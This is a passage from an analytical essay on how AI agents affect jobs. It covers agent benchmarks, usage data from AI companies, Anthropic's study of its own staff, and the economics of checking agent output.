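Furman bases this on the tasks in each post rather than on anyone's ability. As a junior staffer under President Clinton, he tracked data, wrote short memos and drafted reports and speeches. He believes AI directed by the senior economists could do 95 per cent of that job. The other 5 per cent consisted of tasks like fetching Joseph Stiglitz a new tie after a spill. The chair mostly briefs the president, testifies and attends meetings. Furman also thinks some senior economists at the Council of Economic Advisers are less safe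 than junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House body that hires similar people, because those junior staff run meetings and build coalitions.

This is a strong objection to assuming that a job is safe because it combines many tasks. The junior posts did combine many tasks, but counting them would not have shown that nearly all ended in a document that someone else could use without having watched its author write it.

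Several of the replies in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) are largely compatible with Furman's view. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the Council under President Biden, stressed that advisers have to gauge their audience and explain how new data fit the president's agenda, and Furman would keep people for that. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist who worked for Furman at the Council, pointed out that its junior staff went on to run important institutions, which is a reason to keep the posts even if AI can do the work.

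Sahm also argued in Bloomberg Opinion that the Council's most valuable service is stopping bad ideas, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026). Kenneth Arrow, who later won a Nobel prize, used to say that the most useful thing he ever did was write a memo for the Council in the 1960s against widening the Panama Canal with atomic bombs. Staff economists on loan from universities lose little by saying no, and in Sahm's experience they said it more often than political appointees. She also found that juniors were often best at noticing that something was wrong, though sometimes they showed it only by looking puzzled.

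She gave an example from her time there. President Obama wanted to know why, seven years into a recovery, almost half of Americans could not come up with $400 in an emergency without borrowing or selling something. The staff searched every dataset they could find and went through several rounds of memos. Sahm thinks AI would have made the data work faster without producing a better answer, because nobody had one at the time.

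If Sahm is right, analysis and criticism are a strong bundle, because people find a project's flaws while working on it. But her claim that AI rarely points out bad ideas is based on impression, not a test, and ten independent people could still say no to a president. She also accepts that AI could check the Council's figures and free up time for its small, always rushed staff. Her experience is better evidence for keeping some people who will challenge ideas than for keeping a staff of 35.

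Casey Mulligan, who served at the Council in President Trump's first term, disputed Furman's assumption about demand. He built AI tools at two federal offices and reported that "we needed more economists rather than fewer", because faster research led officials to ask for more of it. By the formula above, ten people doing the work of 35 means $a$ is about 0.29, so the Council would need to produce three and a half times as much analysis to keep everybody. A president with one briefing book a night probably would not find a use for that much, though a large department might.

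### Agents that carry the context

Handovers take a lot of effort, largely because the next person does not know what the previous one knew. An agent that finds the data, runs the analysis and drafts the report carries that knowledge from one step to the next. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models this as a chain of steps in which a person checks only the final output.

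A made-up example shows why chains of AI steps grow. Suppose checking any AI output takes a person 30 minutes, AI gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, and the person starts again after a failure. Drafting a report with AI then takes 33 minutes of human time on average. The analysis behind it would also take 33 minutes with AI if checked separately, but only 25 by hand. Doing the analysis by hand and drafting with AI therefore takes 58 minutes. If AI does both steps and the person checks only the report, the chance of success is 81 per cent and the average time is 37 minutes, so the analysis moves to AI even though the person is quicker at that step. If AI got each step right only 50 per cent of the time, the chain would take 120 minutes, compared with 85 if the person did the analysis.

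Better agents can absorb tasks that people do well because those tasks sit between tasks that AI does well. An agent might take over making a consultant's slides for this reason, but a conversation with the client in the middle of the project would interrupt the sequence of AI tasks. Demirer and colleagues found signs of this in records of AI use. AI tended to carry out adjacent steps, and it was more likely to do a given kind of step when it also did the neighbouring ones. The researchers used a language model to order the tasks for many occupations, but documented business processes gave similar results.

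The example also assumes that someone who did not do the analysis can check the report as quickly as someone who did. Sahm's puzzled juniors are a reason to doubt that. If a person needs to have worked with the data to see what is wrong with the conclusion, the analysis and the checking remain bundled.

Garicano thinks the real danger is losing these links. In his talk for Markus' Academy, he argued that if coordination becomes easy, AI will take over more and more tasks until little of the job remains. Many people could do what was left, so its pay would collapse. Imas adds that firms have the strongest reason to automate the last task in a job, because only then can they save the whole salary. One of his readers observed that a worker could become more and more valuable until the job suddenly disappeared.

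When AI automates most of a job, firms may combine the remaining tasks into new jobs. Chin and colleagues found that Upwork postings involving AI asked for slightly more tasks than others, in combinations that clients had rarely requested before generative AI. Their fixed-price budgets were about 52 per cent higher than those of other postings in the same category and month. The higher budgets do not show that AI raised pay, because clients with ambitious projects may be more likely to ask for AI. Demirer and colleagues conclude that AI could make jobs broader or narrower, since it reduces the skill each remaining task needs but can also make it cheaper to divide work between people.

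Agents weaken the links that depend on knowledge much more than those that depend on responsibility. But responsibility alone does not protect many jobs, because one accountant can sign audits that several used to prepare. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds that a bundle can protect the top job while AI eliminates the less expert job that included the automated task. Furman's Council would then have a chair, a few senior advisers and hardly any juniors. The old pattern has continued for radiologists and accountants, who still do the job with better tools. It is most likely to break in jobs where people prepare work for somebody else to present and sign.

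## What agents can do, and how much work is handed to them

Furman's estimate that ten people with AI could do the work of 35 is based on one economist's knowledge of a single office. Broader evidence comes from tests of agents, records of what people ask them to do, and surveys of workers and firms. There is a large gap between what agents can do in tests and how much people use them. By November 2026 the best agent could complete about 41 per cent of the freelance projects in a demanding test, but in June of that year fewer than 1 per cent of the people using OpenAI's products on a personal account had used its agent, Codex, in the previous four weeks.

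### Grading agents on freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested agents on work that professionals had already done. They collected 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, including product animations, floor plans, music and data analysis. Each project has a brief, the files the freelancer started from and the finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few took more than 100 hours, which raises the averages to about 29 hours and $633.

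An agent gets the brief and the files and must produce the finished work without asking the client anything. Three trained people compare the result with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. There is no partial credit, so an agent that makes a good animation but leaves off the last ten seconds fails.

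In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5 per cent of projects, six out of 240. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, almost half of the failures involved amateurish work and more than a third involved missing or unfinished parts. Scores have risen quickly since then. The table's figures up to July 2026 come from the organisations that run the test, including those in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The last two figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

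| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| September 2026 (model's release) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Some of the early rise came from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that agents originally had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The 2.5 per cent figure therefore probably understated what even the 2025 models could do. Test conditions are less likely to explain the latest jump, because Anthropic's table gives only 17.9 per cent for Fable 5.1, released two months before Fable 5.2.

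The test depends on human graders, who are slow and expensive. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an AI grader, but it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was a crude, untextured shape. To notice this, a grader has to open the 3D model in the right software and look around, which agents still do badly.

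How long a project took a person hardly predicts whether an agent can do it. Transcribing music is fairly quick for a skilled professional, but the models of mid-2026 could not do it well. They took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours. The distinction between routine and non-routine tasks doesn't predict their failures either, since few of these projects are routine.

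An automation rate of 41 per cent also doesn't mean that clients should give agents 41 per cent of their projects, because they don't know in advance which ones will succeed. Suppose a client always tries an agent first and hires a freelancer if it fails. This saves money only if:

$$c + k < p \times F$$

Here $c$ is the cost of running the agent, $k$ is the cost of checking its work, $p$ is the chance of success and $F$ is the freelancer's fee. For a $200 project, the agent and the checking together can cost at most $5 when the success rate is 2.5 per cent, $32 when it is 15.8 per cent and $83 when it is 41.3 per cent.

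The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. Even with a success rate of 41.3 per cent, an agent that used the full amount would not be worth using on a $200 project. It would be worth using on a project at the average price of $633, where it would break even at $261 of computing. These figures are rough, because many projects need less than $150 and agents may not succeed equally often on cheap and expensive work. They still help explain how ability can rise for a long time with little effect on use, and why use might then grow suddenly.

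### Office documents and open theorems

OpenAI's GDPval test is closer to ordinary office work. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote its 1,320 tasks, which take a person seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a price quote. In another, a supervisor at a detective agency combines two field investigators' reports into one report on an insurance claim. Experts compare the AI's document with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie. In the first results, in 2025, the best model won or tied 47.6 per cent of the time. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60 per cent of comparisons and tied another 14 per cent.

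More recent scores compare models only with each other. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points and Fable 5.2 had 1,830. With a 36-point lead, Opus should win about 55 per cent of comparisons between the two, but the margins of error are wide enough that the models could be equally good.

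Yet Fable 5.2 completes almost twice as many projects in the Remote Labor Index as Opus 5.5. The index is mostly visual work, and Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for designing objects. Much of the jump to 41.3 per cent may therefore come from better drawing and 3D modelling, so it does not show that AI's ability to write reports or contracts doubled in the same two months.

Progress in abstract reasoning has been even more striking, and AI now proves major theorems that had long been open. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems. Nobody can write down rules for finding a new proof, so people are no longer the only ones who can do non-routine abstract work. But on GDPval's office tasks, the same model scored slightly lower, by about 45 points, than the earlier GPT-5.6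 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). It also took fewer steps per task, 24 compared with 45. The goal of an office task is less exactly defined than that of a proof, because a good memo depends on what its reader already knows and wants.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index start by giving the agent everything it needs, and let it submit its work only once. Brand and Burnham point out that office workers usually have to ask what a client wants, respond to feedback and take account of their company's policies. APEX-Agents, a test of work in investment banking, consulting and law, hides the relevant files among irrelevant ones. Its tasks take an expert about two hours, but the best score in February 2026 was only 30 per cent. Its creators deliberately made the tasks hard for AI, so the irrelevant files aren't the only reason for the low score.

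The Remote Labor Index also leaves out projects that require conversation with a client, such as tutoring, and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. In Garicano's terms, these tests consist mostly of weak bundles. A test can include a project only if someone has already separated it from the rest of a job and described what the finished work should contain. Clients do this for freelancers, but employees often do it themselves. Even if an agent scored 100 per cent and could take over nearly all such projects, firms would still need people to decide which projects to do. Brand and Burnham expect professionals to spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

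### What people hand over

Anthropic, OpenAI and Perplexity have each studied how people use their products. All three benefit commercially from evidence that customers trust AI with valuable work, and each sees only its own users. Their researchers mostly use AI to classify private conversations, which outsiders cannot check. The Center for AI Safety's grader was too generous, which is a reason to be cautious about such judgements.

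The longest record is the Anthropic Economic Index, in which Claude classifies samples of conversations by how the person and the AI worked together. Anthropic counts a conversation as automation if the person gives an instruction, such as "translate this document", or only sends back corrections, such as asking for a more casual email. It counts a conversation as augmentation if the person learns something, develops a piece of work with Claude or asks for comments on it. This definition of automation is fairly broad, because it includes people who correct an email five times as well as people who take the first result.

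In February 2025, Anthropic classified 43 per cent of chat conversations as automation. Two months later, it reported a share of 79 per cent in Claude Code. By September, the share in chat had risen to about 50 per cent, and Anthropic's first figure for businesses that connect their own software directly to Claude was 77 per cent. In data from November 2025, augmentation was back to just over half of chat conversations, while those businesses still mainly used Claude for automation.

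People may be delegating more even though the trend in chat is flat, because some of them have moved to agents. Suppose all use is chat at first and half of it is automation. If half of all use then moves to agents, where 80 per cent is automation, the overall share of automation rises to 65 per cent while the share in chat stays at 50 per cent. Chat data alone therefore cannot test Amodei's prediction in May 2025 that companies would shift towards automation within about two years.

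Anthropic's latest report, which covers the spring of 2026, uses a scale from 1 to 5 to measure how many decisions people leave to Claude. Translating a document scores low and building a website scores high. Sessions in Claude Code average 0.37 points more than conversations in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the difference arises because people leave more decisions to Claude Code on the same tasks. When the task is to produce a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation has 13 rounds of messages, while the median Claude Code session has one message from the person. The gap is smaller but remains when the same model runs both, so the product affects how much people delegate.

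When an AI does more work, the person using it can end up doing more too. In work conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations, Claude writes 1.34 times as much per reply as it does for tasks from the worst-paid third, and users send 1.53 times as many messages. That looks more like augmentation than automation, at least in chat and Cowork.

People have taken up agents unevenly, according to OpenAI's data. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares people with personal accounts, those with business accounts and OpenAI's own staff in June 2026.

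| | Personal accounts | Business accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who had used Codex in the past four weeks | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Codex's share of the text that Codex and ChatGPT produced | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who ran only one agent at a time that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

On business accounts, fewer than one in five active users used the agent, but it produced most of the text. People who use agents tend to use AI heavily, and agents generate a lot of text as they work, including code and notes that people may never read. The amount of text is therefore a poor guide to the value of the work. Counting users hides how much each person uses the agent, because someone who asks Codex one question counts the same as someone who runs five agents all day. Anthropic finds that people who have adopted its coding agent also use it heavily,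 spending an average of 20 hours a week with it.

People are also giving agents longer tasks. In December 2025, 2.1 per cent of Codex users with personal accounts requested at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6 per cent did so in a month. But Codex users are under 1 per cent of all active users with personal accounts, so only about two or three in a thousand of those active users made such a request. An AI model estimated the hours from the wording of each request, and the figures do not show whether Codex completed the task.

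The most detailed comparison of an agent with an older kind of AI product comes from Perplexity, which offers an AI search engine called Search and an agent called Computer. In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) compared Search and Computer sessions with almost identical requests. Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session and Search for 33 seconds. They estimate that the tasks would take a person 269 minutes with Search and 36 minutes with Computer, a saving of 87 per cent.

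The machine times come from Perplexity's records, but nobody timed people doing the tasks. In an article with the same title, Yang explains that the researchers estimated how long a person would need for each action Computer had carried out, and allowed ten minutes for supervising it. The 36 minutes therefore seem to be 26 minutes of machine work and ten of supervision. If supervision took an hour, the total would be 86 minutes and the saving would still be 68 per cent.

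It is harder to know whether the users would otherwise have spent four and a half hours on these tasks. Many might have settled for a quick answer from Search, in which case the agent did extra work rather than saving time. The study found signs of this among people who used both products, as 23 per cent of requests to Computer included a kind of activity that did not appear in the requests to Search. An online summary of *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* gives the share of abstract or non-routine requests as 71 per cent for Computer and 53 per cent for Search. As the Search figure shows, people already brought non-routine questions to AI before they had agents.

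Computer stopped to ask for approval, information or clarification in 38 per cent of the matched sessions, compared with under 1 per cent for Search. Users interrupted the two products about equally often, in 3 to 4 per cent of sessions. They let the agent run for much longer, but they were early adopters, and Yang warns that later users may behave differently.

### How many workers and firms use AI

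Company records cannot show how many people use no AI at all, so researchers also rely on surveys. The answers depend heavily on the wording. In the autumn of 2025, about 10 per cent of firms told the US Census Bureau that they had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. Later that year the bureau began asking about use in any business function, including marketing and bookkeeping, and the share rose to roughly 17 per cent. Most of that increase came from the new question.

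Surveys of individuals show much higher rates of AI use. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025. About 37 per cent used it for work, but it was involved in less than 6 per cent of all working hours. The share of workers using AI can exceed the share of firms because a shop with two employees and a bank with 50,000 each count as one firm, and because people use AI without telling their employers. These surveys are more than a year old and mostly measure the use of chatbots, so they provide little evidence about agents.

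Bick and his colleagues compared this with earlier technologies. Three years after the IBM PC went on sale in 1981, about 20 per cent of people used a personal computer. Three years after the internet opened to commercial traffic in 1995, about 30 per cent used it. Generative AI spread considerably faster by this measure, but a household in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine to use a computer, whereas anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free. The small share of working hours in which people use AI shows that using it is very different from reorganising work around it.

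### Whether organisations set the pace

In a November 2026 essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that how quickly AI affects society will depend more on change in people and organisations than on change in AI's capabilities. If they are right, the score on the Remote Labor Index could double without much effect on employment for years.

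The standard example is electricity, which Johnston and colleagues take from a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David. Factories gained little when they first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and kept everything else in place. The large gains came when they gave machines their own small motors and rearranged the factory floor, which took decades. A law firm that gives its associates an agent but still bills by the hour and has the same partner approve every draft has likewise adopted a new technology without reorganizing its work.

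Johnston and colleagues' data support the argument that ability alone does not decide how people use AI. If it did, they reason, use would be similar wherever the same model was available. Comparing all OpenAI staff with all outside users is not quite fair because OpenAI employs so many programmers, so legal teams make a better comparison. For the average legal worker at other companies, Codex produced 1.9 per cent of their AI-generated text. In OpenAI's legal and recruiting departments, its share rose from close to zero in January 2026 to about 20 per cent by early April, and to roughly 75 per cent within another month.

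The same episode supports the main reply to Kapoor and his co-authors, that agents make their own adoption easier. A factory owner had to rebuild the plant to get the full benefit of electric motors, while an office worker can try a new way of working in an afternoon and abandon it the next day. Johnston and colleagues suggest that new ways of working may therefore spread faster than they did with earlier technologies. Agents can also operate ordinary office programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, so a firm may not have to replace its software first.

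Few workplaces are more favourable to agents than OpenAI. Its staff know the models well and can use them without limit, and the company ran training sessions during the months when use rose. Even so, its lawyers began using Codex heavily only about a year after the tool's first release. Agents make it easier to experiment, but a firm still has to decide who is responsible for an agent's mistakes and which files it may open. An agent's speed also does little to shorten a negotiation with a regulator or an insurer. Kapoor and his co-authors are probably right about large, regulated organisations over the next few years, and the productivity figures so far fit their view. Their argument is weaker for programmers, freelancers and small firms, who can change how they work without asking anybody.

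In a 2026 Anthropic survey of about 9,700 regular Claude users, over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. The sample is far from typical, since about 30 per cent of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of US workers. Estimates of the share of their tasks that AI could already do were about ten percentage points lower among respondents with at least 15 years' experience than among beginners. When asked what AI would never be able to do, people most often mentioned judgement and knowledge of their particular situation.

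The first regularity, that machines take routine tasks and people keep the rest, no longer describes what machines can do. In everyday work, it has started to break down among programmers and other heavy users of agents, who hand over whole assignments that would take a person a day. It still holds for most other workers, who use AI for a small part of their working hours and do most of their non-routine work themselves.

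## Checking and directing agents as human work

People who give an agent a day's work still have to explain what they want and decide whether the result is good enough. If this takes enough of their time, supervising agents could be the next example of reinstatement, in which people gain new tasks as machines take over old ones. Earlier technologies created new work on a very large scale. The evidence on agents is much thinner, and the most detailed part comes from Anthropic's study of its own staff.

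### Job titles since 1940

In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller traced the growth of new work using the US Census Bureau's index of the job titles people write on its forms. They compared editions from different decades to find when each title first appeared. Mental-health counsellors, conference planners and wind turbine technicians all entered the index after 1940. By 2018, about 60 per cent of employment was in kinds of work that the 1940 index did not list.

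If the share of employment in the old titles shrank at a steady rate over those 78 years, it fell by only about 1.2 per cent a year. The new work also went to different people after about 1980. Until then, much of it was in factories and offices at middling pay. Afterwards, it was mostly either professional work for graduates or low-paid service work.

The economists also compared patents with descriptions of jobs. New job titles tended to appear where inventions extended what an occupation could produce. Where inventions automated tasks workers already did, employment fell without new titles to make up for it, and these losses have grown since 1980.

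A new job title can describe old work, so the 60 per cent figure may overstate how much people's tasks changed. Still, nobody in 1940 could have listed these jobs, so being unable to name the jobs AI will create is not a reason to think there will be none. This does not address Amodei's worry that AI will be able to do the new jobs too. Wind turbines created work for technicians because turbines cannot repair themselves, but agents can write instructions for other agents and check their output.

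### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, present their employer as a possible early sign of what other companies will experience. McCrory, the head of economics who expected no noticeable rise in unemployment, is a co-author. The team used personnel records, logs of AI use, measures of output, staff surveys, Slack messages, calendars, interviewers' scorecards on applicants, and interviews with 17 employees. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary, notes that Anthropic published only totals and charts. Nobody outside the company can therefore repeat the analysis.

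By August 2026, the agents that employees ran directly worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research departments, the ratio was 19 to 1. The researchers added up the running time of all agents, including those running at the same time, left out waits of more than 30 minutes, and assumed that each employee works 40 hours a week. Since a week has 168 hours, one agent per employee running day and night would produce a ratio of 4.2. The ratio shows how heavily the staff use agents, but it does not mean that agents do six-sevenths of the work, because an agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's.

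Output also rose quickly. Code changes per engineer increased about fivefold in six months, and lawyers processed more contracts. To separate the effect of agents from the company's growth, the researchers compared 192 engineers who took up agents with 74 who had not, and found that output rose after people adopted them. Agents' code was no more likely to disappear within 90 days than code the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. However, engineers chose when to start using agents, and someone who started at the beginning of a big project might have written more code that month anyway.

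Juniors made up 27 per cent of the people Anthropic hired for technical jobs in early 2025 and 9 per cent by mid-2026. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21 to 14 per cent. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the study at length, stresses that these are shares of a company that tripled in size within a year. Technical staff went from 61 to 56 per cent of all employees, so a company that grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people would have gone from about 128 junior technical employees to about 235. The dates of these figures do not match exactly, but the number of juniors probably grew a good deal even though their share fell by a third.

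Some managers did attribute the change to AI. Core technical teams began to discuss needing fewer juniors in January 2026, and by April engineering and research teams had made hiring them a lower priority. In a survey that month, about a third of machine-learning team managers and a fifth of software team managers said they were hiring less because of AI. In non-technical departments, juniors' share of new hires hardly changed and was still about a quarter.

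### Waiting for a person

In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80 per cent of the time waiting for somebody to respond. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what agents produce. They also estimate how long employees, reading 250 words a minute, would need to get through everything their agents write in a week. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists the results by department.

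| Department | Hours needed to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

At that speed, 424 hours of reading covers about 6.4 million words. Nobody reads that much, so engineers must leave most of it unread or have software check it.

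The waiting time is weaker evidence of a bottleneck than it seems. Hochstein, who writes about software and its failures, points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent may cost very little. Better evidence would be a comparison showing that teams with more time for review also finish more work.

Employees devote a larger share of their AI use to managing agents, which the researchers call "meta-work". They write standing instructions, plan jobs that involve several agents, build dashboards to monitor them, and set one agent to review another. The researchers had software classify one-line summaries of 2,000 chats, and the share about meta-work rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. These figures are shares of Claude sessions and don't measure how long people spend on meta-work, although Bot Mutiny's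 *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026), which relays an article in the Guardian, gives the latter figure as 22 per cent of employees' time.

Some of the new work exists because agents are bad at working with people. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as for help with a bleeding finger. Hochstein relates this to cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety research that began in the early 1980s, when computers were taking over control of dangerous equipment. Its central finding was that automation changes people's work and creates new kinds of work, rather than just leaving them with less to do.

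Hiring has changed to match, with interviewers' scorecards for technical jobs now mentioning autonomy and judgement more often and specialist knowledge less. The share mentioning skill with AI tools rose from about 5 to 15 per cent for technical jobs and from 7 to 28 per cent for others, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese summary of the study. Hochstein expected Anthropic to keep judging these qualities through ordinary coding and design interviews. Later in October, TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026) reported that Felix Rieseberg, who has led engineering on the Claude Code desktop app, had stopped using coding interviews.

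The clearest case of new tasks replacing old ones is a design team that wrote short texts such as the greetings on Claude's website. In spring 2026 the team started using AI to write them, and its members moved on to writing prompts for Claude and tests of its behaviour. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that employees with at least a year at Anthropic were 50 per cent more likely to change department in any month of 2026 than in 2025. The median employee's time in meetings also rose by 20 per cent, partly because the company had grown. But changing department would be much harder at a company with a stable headcount than at one that has just tripled in size and has vacancies to fill.

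### How far Anthropic can stand for other companies

Anthropic published the study ten days before its share-offering document. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing. Their doubts have some basis in the text, which describes employees as "a thin layer atop a growing contingent of AI agents" and suggests that one-person companies could earn billions. Both ideas would appeal to investors deciding what agents are worth.

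Anthropic also stresses how long agents sit waiting, and admits that none of its measures to protect staff "directly address the slowdown in junior hires". A company that wanted only to promote agents would be unlikely to do either. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to be wary of eye-catching figures such as agent hours, but a weaker reason to doubt the junior shares, which come from personnel records.

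Even if the figures are accurate, they might not apply elsewhere. Anthropic's staff know the models unusually well, and much of what they produce is code, which they can test by running it. Its revenue per employee, adjusted for inflation, is two to four times what Google and Meta had at the same age. A company that rich can outbid other employers for experienced engineers, which would lower its share of juniors even without AI.

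Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026), by three of the same researchers, draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles around it. All the companies use Anthropic's product, and interviews cannot show how common the pattern is. The interviews do suggest that other heavy users are moving in the same direction as Anthropic, though not necessarily as far.

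### When agents are cheap and checking is not

In February, eight months before Anthropic's study, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) built a theory around this bottleneck in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. The theory has two cost curves. The cost to automate, $c_A$, is the cost of having an agent carry out a task, and it falls quickly as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost to verify, $c_H$, is the cost of having a person establish that the result is right. It falls slowly, if at all, because it depends on human time and experience, and on how long mistakes take to show.

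The measurability gap, $\Delta m$, is the difference between what agents can do and what people can feasibly check. It widens as $c_A$ falls, because agents take on more tasks while people have no more time to check the results. Catalini and colleagues argue that the important distinction is now whether a task has a measurable result, rather than whether it is routine. They sort work into four zones, and the table adds an example of each.

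| | People can afford to check it | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: converting invoices into a spreadsheet | Runaway risk zone: running a company's investments for 20 years |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone: repairing a roof | Pure tacit zone: building trust between two rival departments |

A made-up example shows how checking limits the gain. An analyst who earns $50 an hour needs eight hours to write a report, so the report costs $400 in labor. If an agent writes it, the analyst still needs two hours to check it, which costs $100 in labor.

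| Cost of the agent | Cost of checking | Total cost | Checking as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $200 | 50% |
| $10 | $100 | $110 | 91% |
| $1 | $100 | $101 | 99% |

The first tenfold drop in the agent's price saves $90 per report, and the next saves only $9. However cheap the agent becomes, an analyst who takes two hours to check each report can check at most 20 in a 40-hour week, compared with the five they could write by hand. Cutting the check to one hour would double that limit.

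Each report now needs two hours of human work instead of eight, so analysts will have less work than before unless clients want four times as many reports. This is true even though checking is now nearly the whole cost of a report.

The firm might also skip the check. Suppose 2 per cent of reports contain a mistake that would do $20,000 of damage and that a $100 check would catch. Checking then prevents an average loss of $400 per report. If the firm bears only $2,000 of the damage and others bear the rest, checking saves the firm just $40 on average, so it makes more money by not checking. Catalini and colleagues call this a "Trojan Horse" externality, and they expect competition to push firms towards it. How much checking people do therefore depends on who pays for mistakes as well as on how many mistakes agents make.

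### Whether people have to do the checking

In the theory, checking takes human time, but for some work this is no longer true. A computer program can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, so people only have to confirm that the theorem is the one they meant to prove. Programmers run automated tests on their code. Catalini and colleagues themselves note that the first successful AI products were those whose output a person could judge in seconds, such as images and short pieces of code.

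Anthropic's figures also fit poorly with a strict version of the theory. An engineer who read code for 40 hours would get through less than a tenth of what their agents write in a week. Yet agents' code lasted as well as handwritten code. Perhaps tests and AI reviewers catch most of the mistakes, or perhaps mistakes in code that nobody reads take longer than 90 days to be found. Catalini and colleagues would expect hidden mistakes to build up, and a longer follow-up could show whether they do.

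AI reviewers help less if they make the same mistakes as the agents they review. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10 per cent of reports and a second agent misses a fifth of those mistakes. If the two fail independently, 2 per cent of reports go out wrong, and a third agent that also misses a fifth, independently of the others, lowers this to 0.4 per cent. Now suppose all three are copies of one model, and the reviewers always miss the same half of the mistakes and independently miss a fifth of the rest. Then 6 per cent of reports go out wrong after one review and 5.2 per cent after two, and adding more copies can't bring the figure below 5 per cent.

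Hadfield and Koh warn of the same problem across the economy, because many firms may run copies of the same agent. They point to the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a stock market fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. AI reviewers can also be too lenient, as the Center for AI Safety's AI grader was with freelance projects.

People may need to check only the doubtful cases, though. Hadfield and Koh describe a fact-checking experiment in which Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that letting the AI decide alone whenever it was confident enough was nearly optimal. An analyst who had to check only one report in five could handle 100 a week instead of 20. This approach works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and the doctors who used CheXpert could not tell when to trust it.

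A person does not have to make the final decision. In a model by Zhong that Hadfield and Koh discuss, each decision-maker in a chain can correct mistakes or spoil correct answers. The one with the highest ratio of the share of mistakes corrected to the share of correct answers spoiled should go last. If a person corrects 60 per cent of mistakes and spoils 3 per cent of correct answers, their ratio is 20. They should go after an AI that corrects 50 per cent and spoils 5 per cent, because its ratio is 10. If the AI learns to spoil only 1 per cent, its ratio rises to 50 and it should go last.

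In Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (January 2026), McCrory said that Claude tended to struggle most with the most complex tasks people gave it, which made human oversight of them more valuable. This is the best argument that demand for expert checkers will last, but it applies to fewer tasks as models improve. Experts may speed this up by recording how they judge work, because developers can use those records to train a system to do the judging. Catalini and colleagues call this problem the "Codifier's Curse".

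### Incomplete instructions and liability

Checking an agent's work is harder when its instructions do not cover a situation. Like employment contracts, these instructions are almost always incomplete. An employee whose manager asks for cheaper travel knows not to book a flight that lands after the meeting. Employees fill such gaps with shared norms, and wanting to keep their jobs gives them another reason to respect the manager's intentions.

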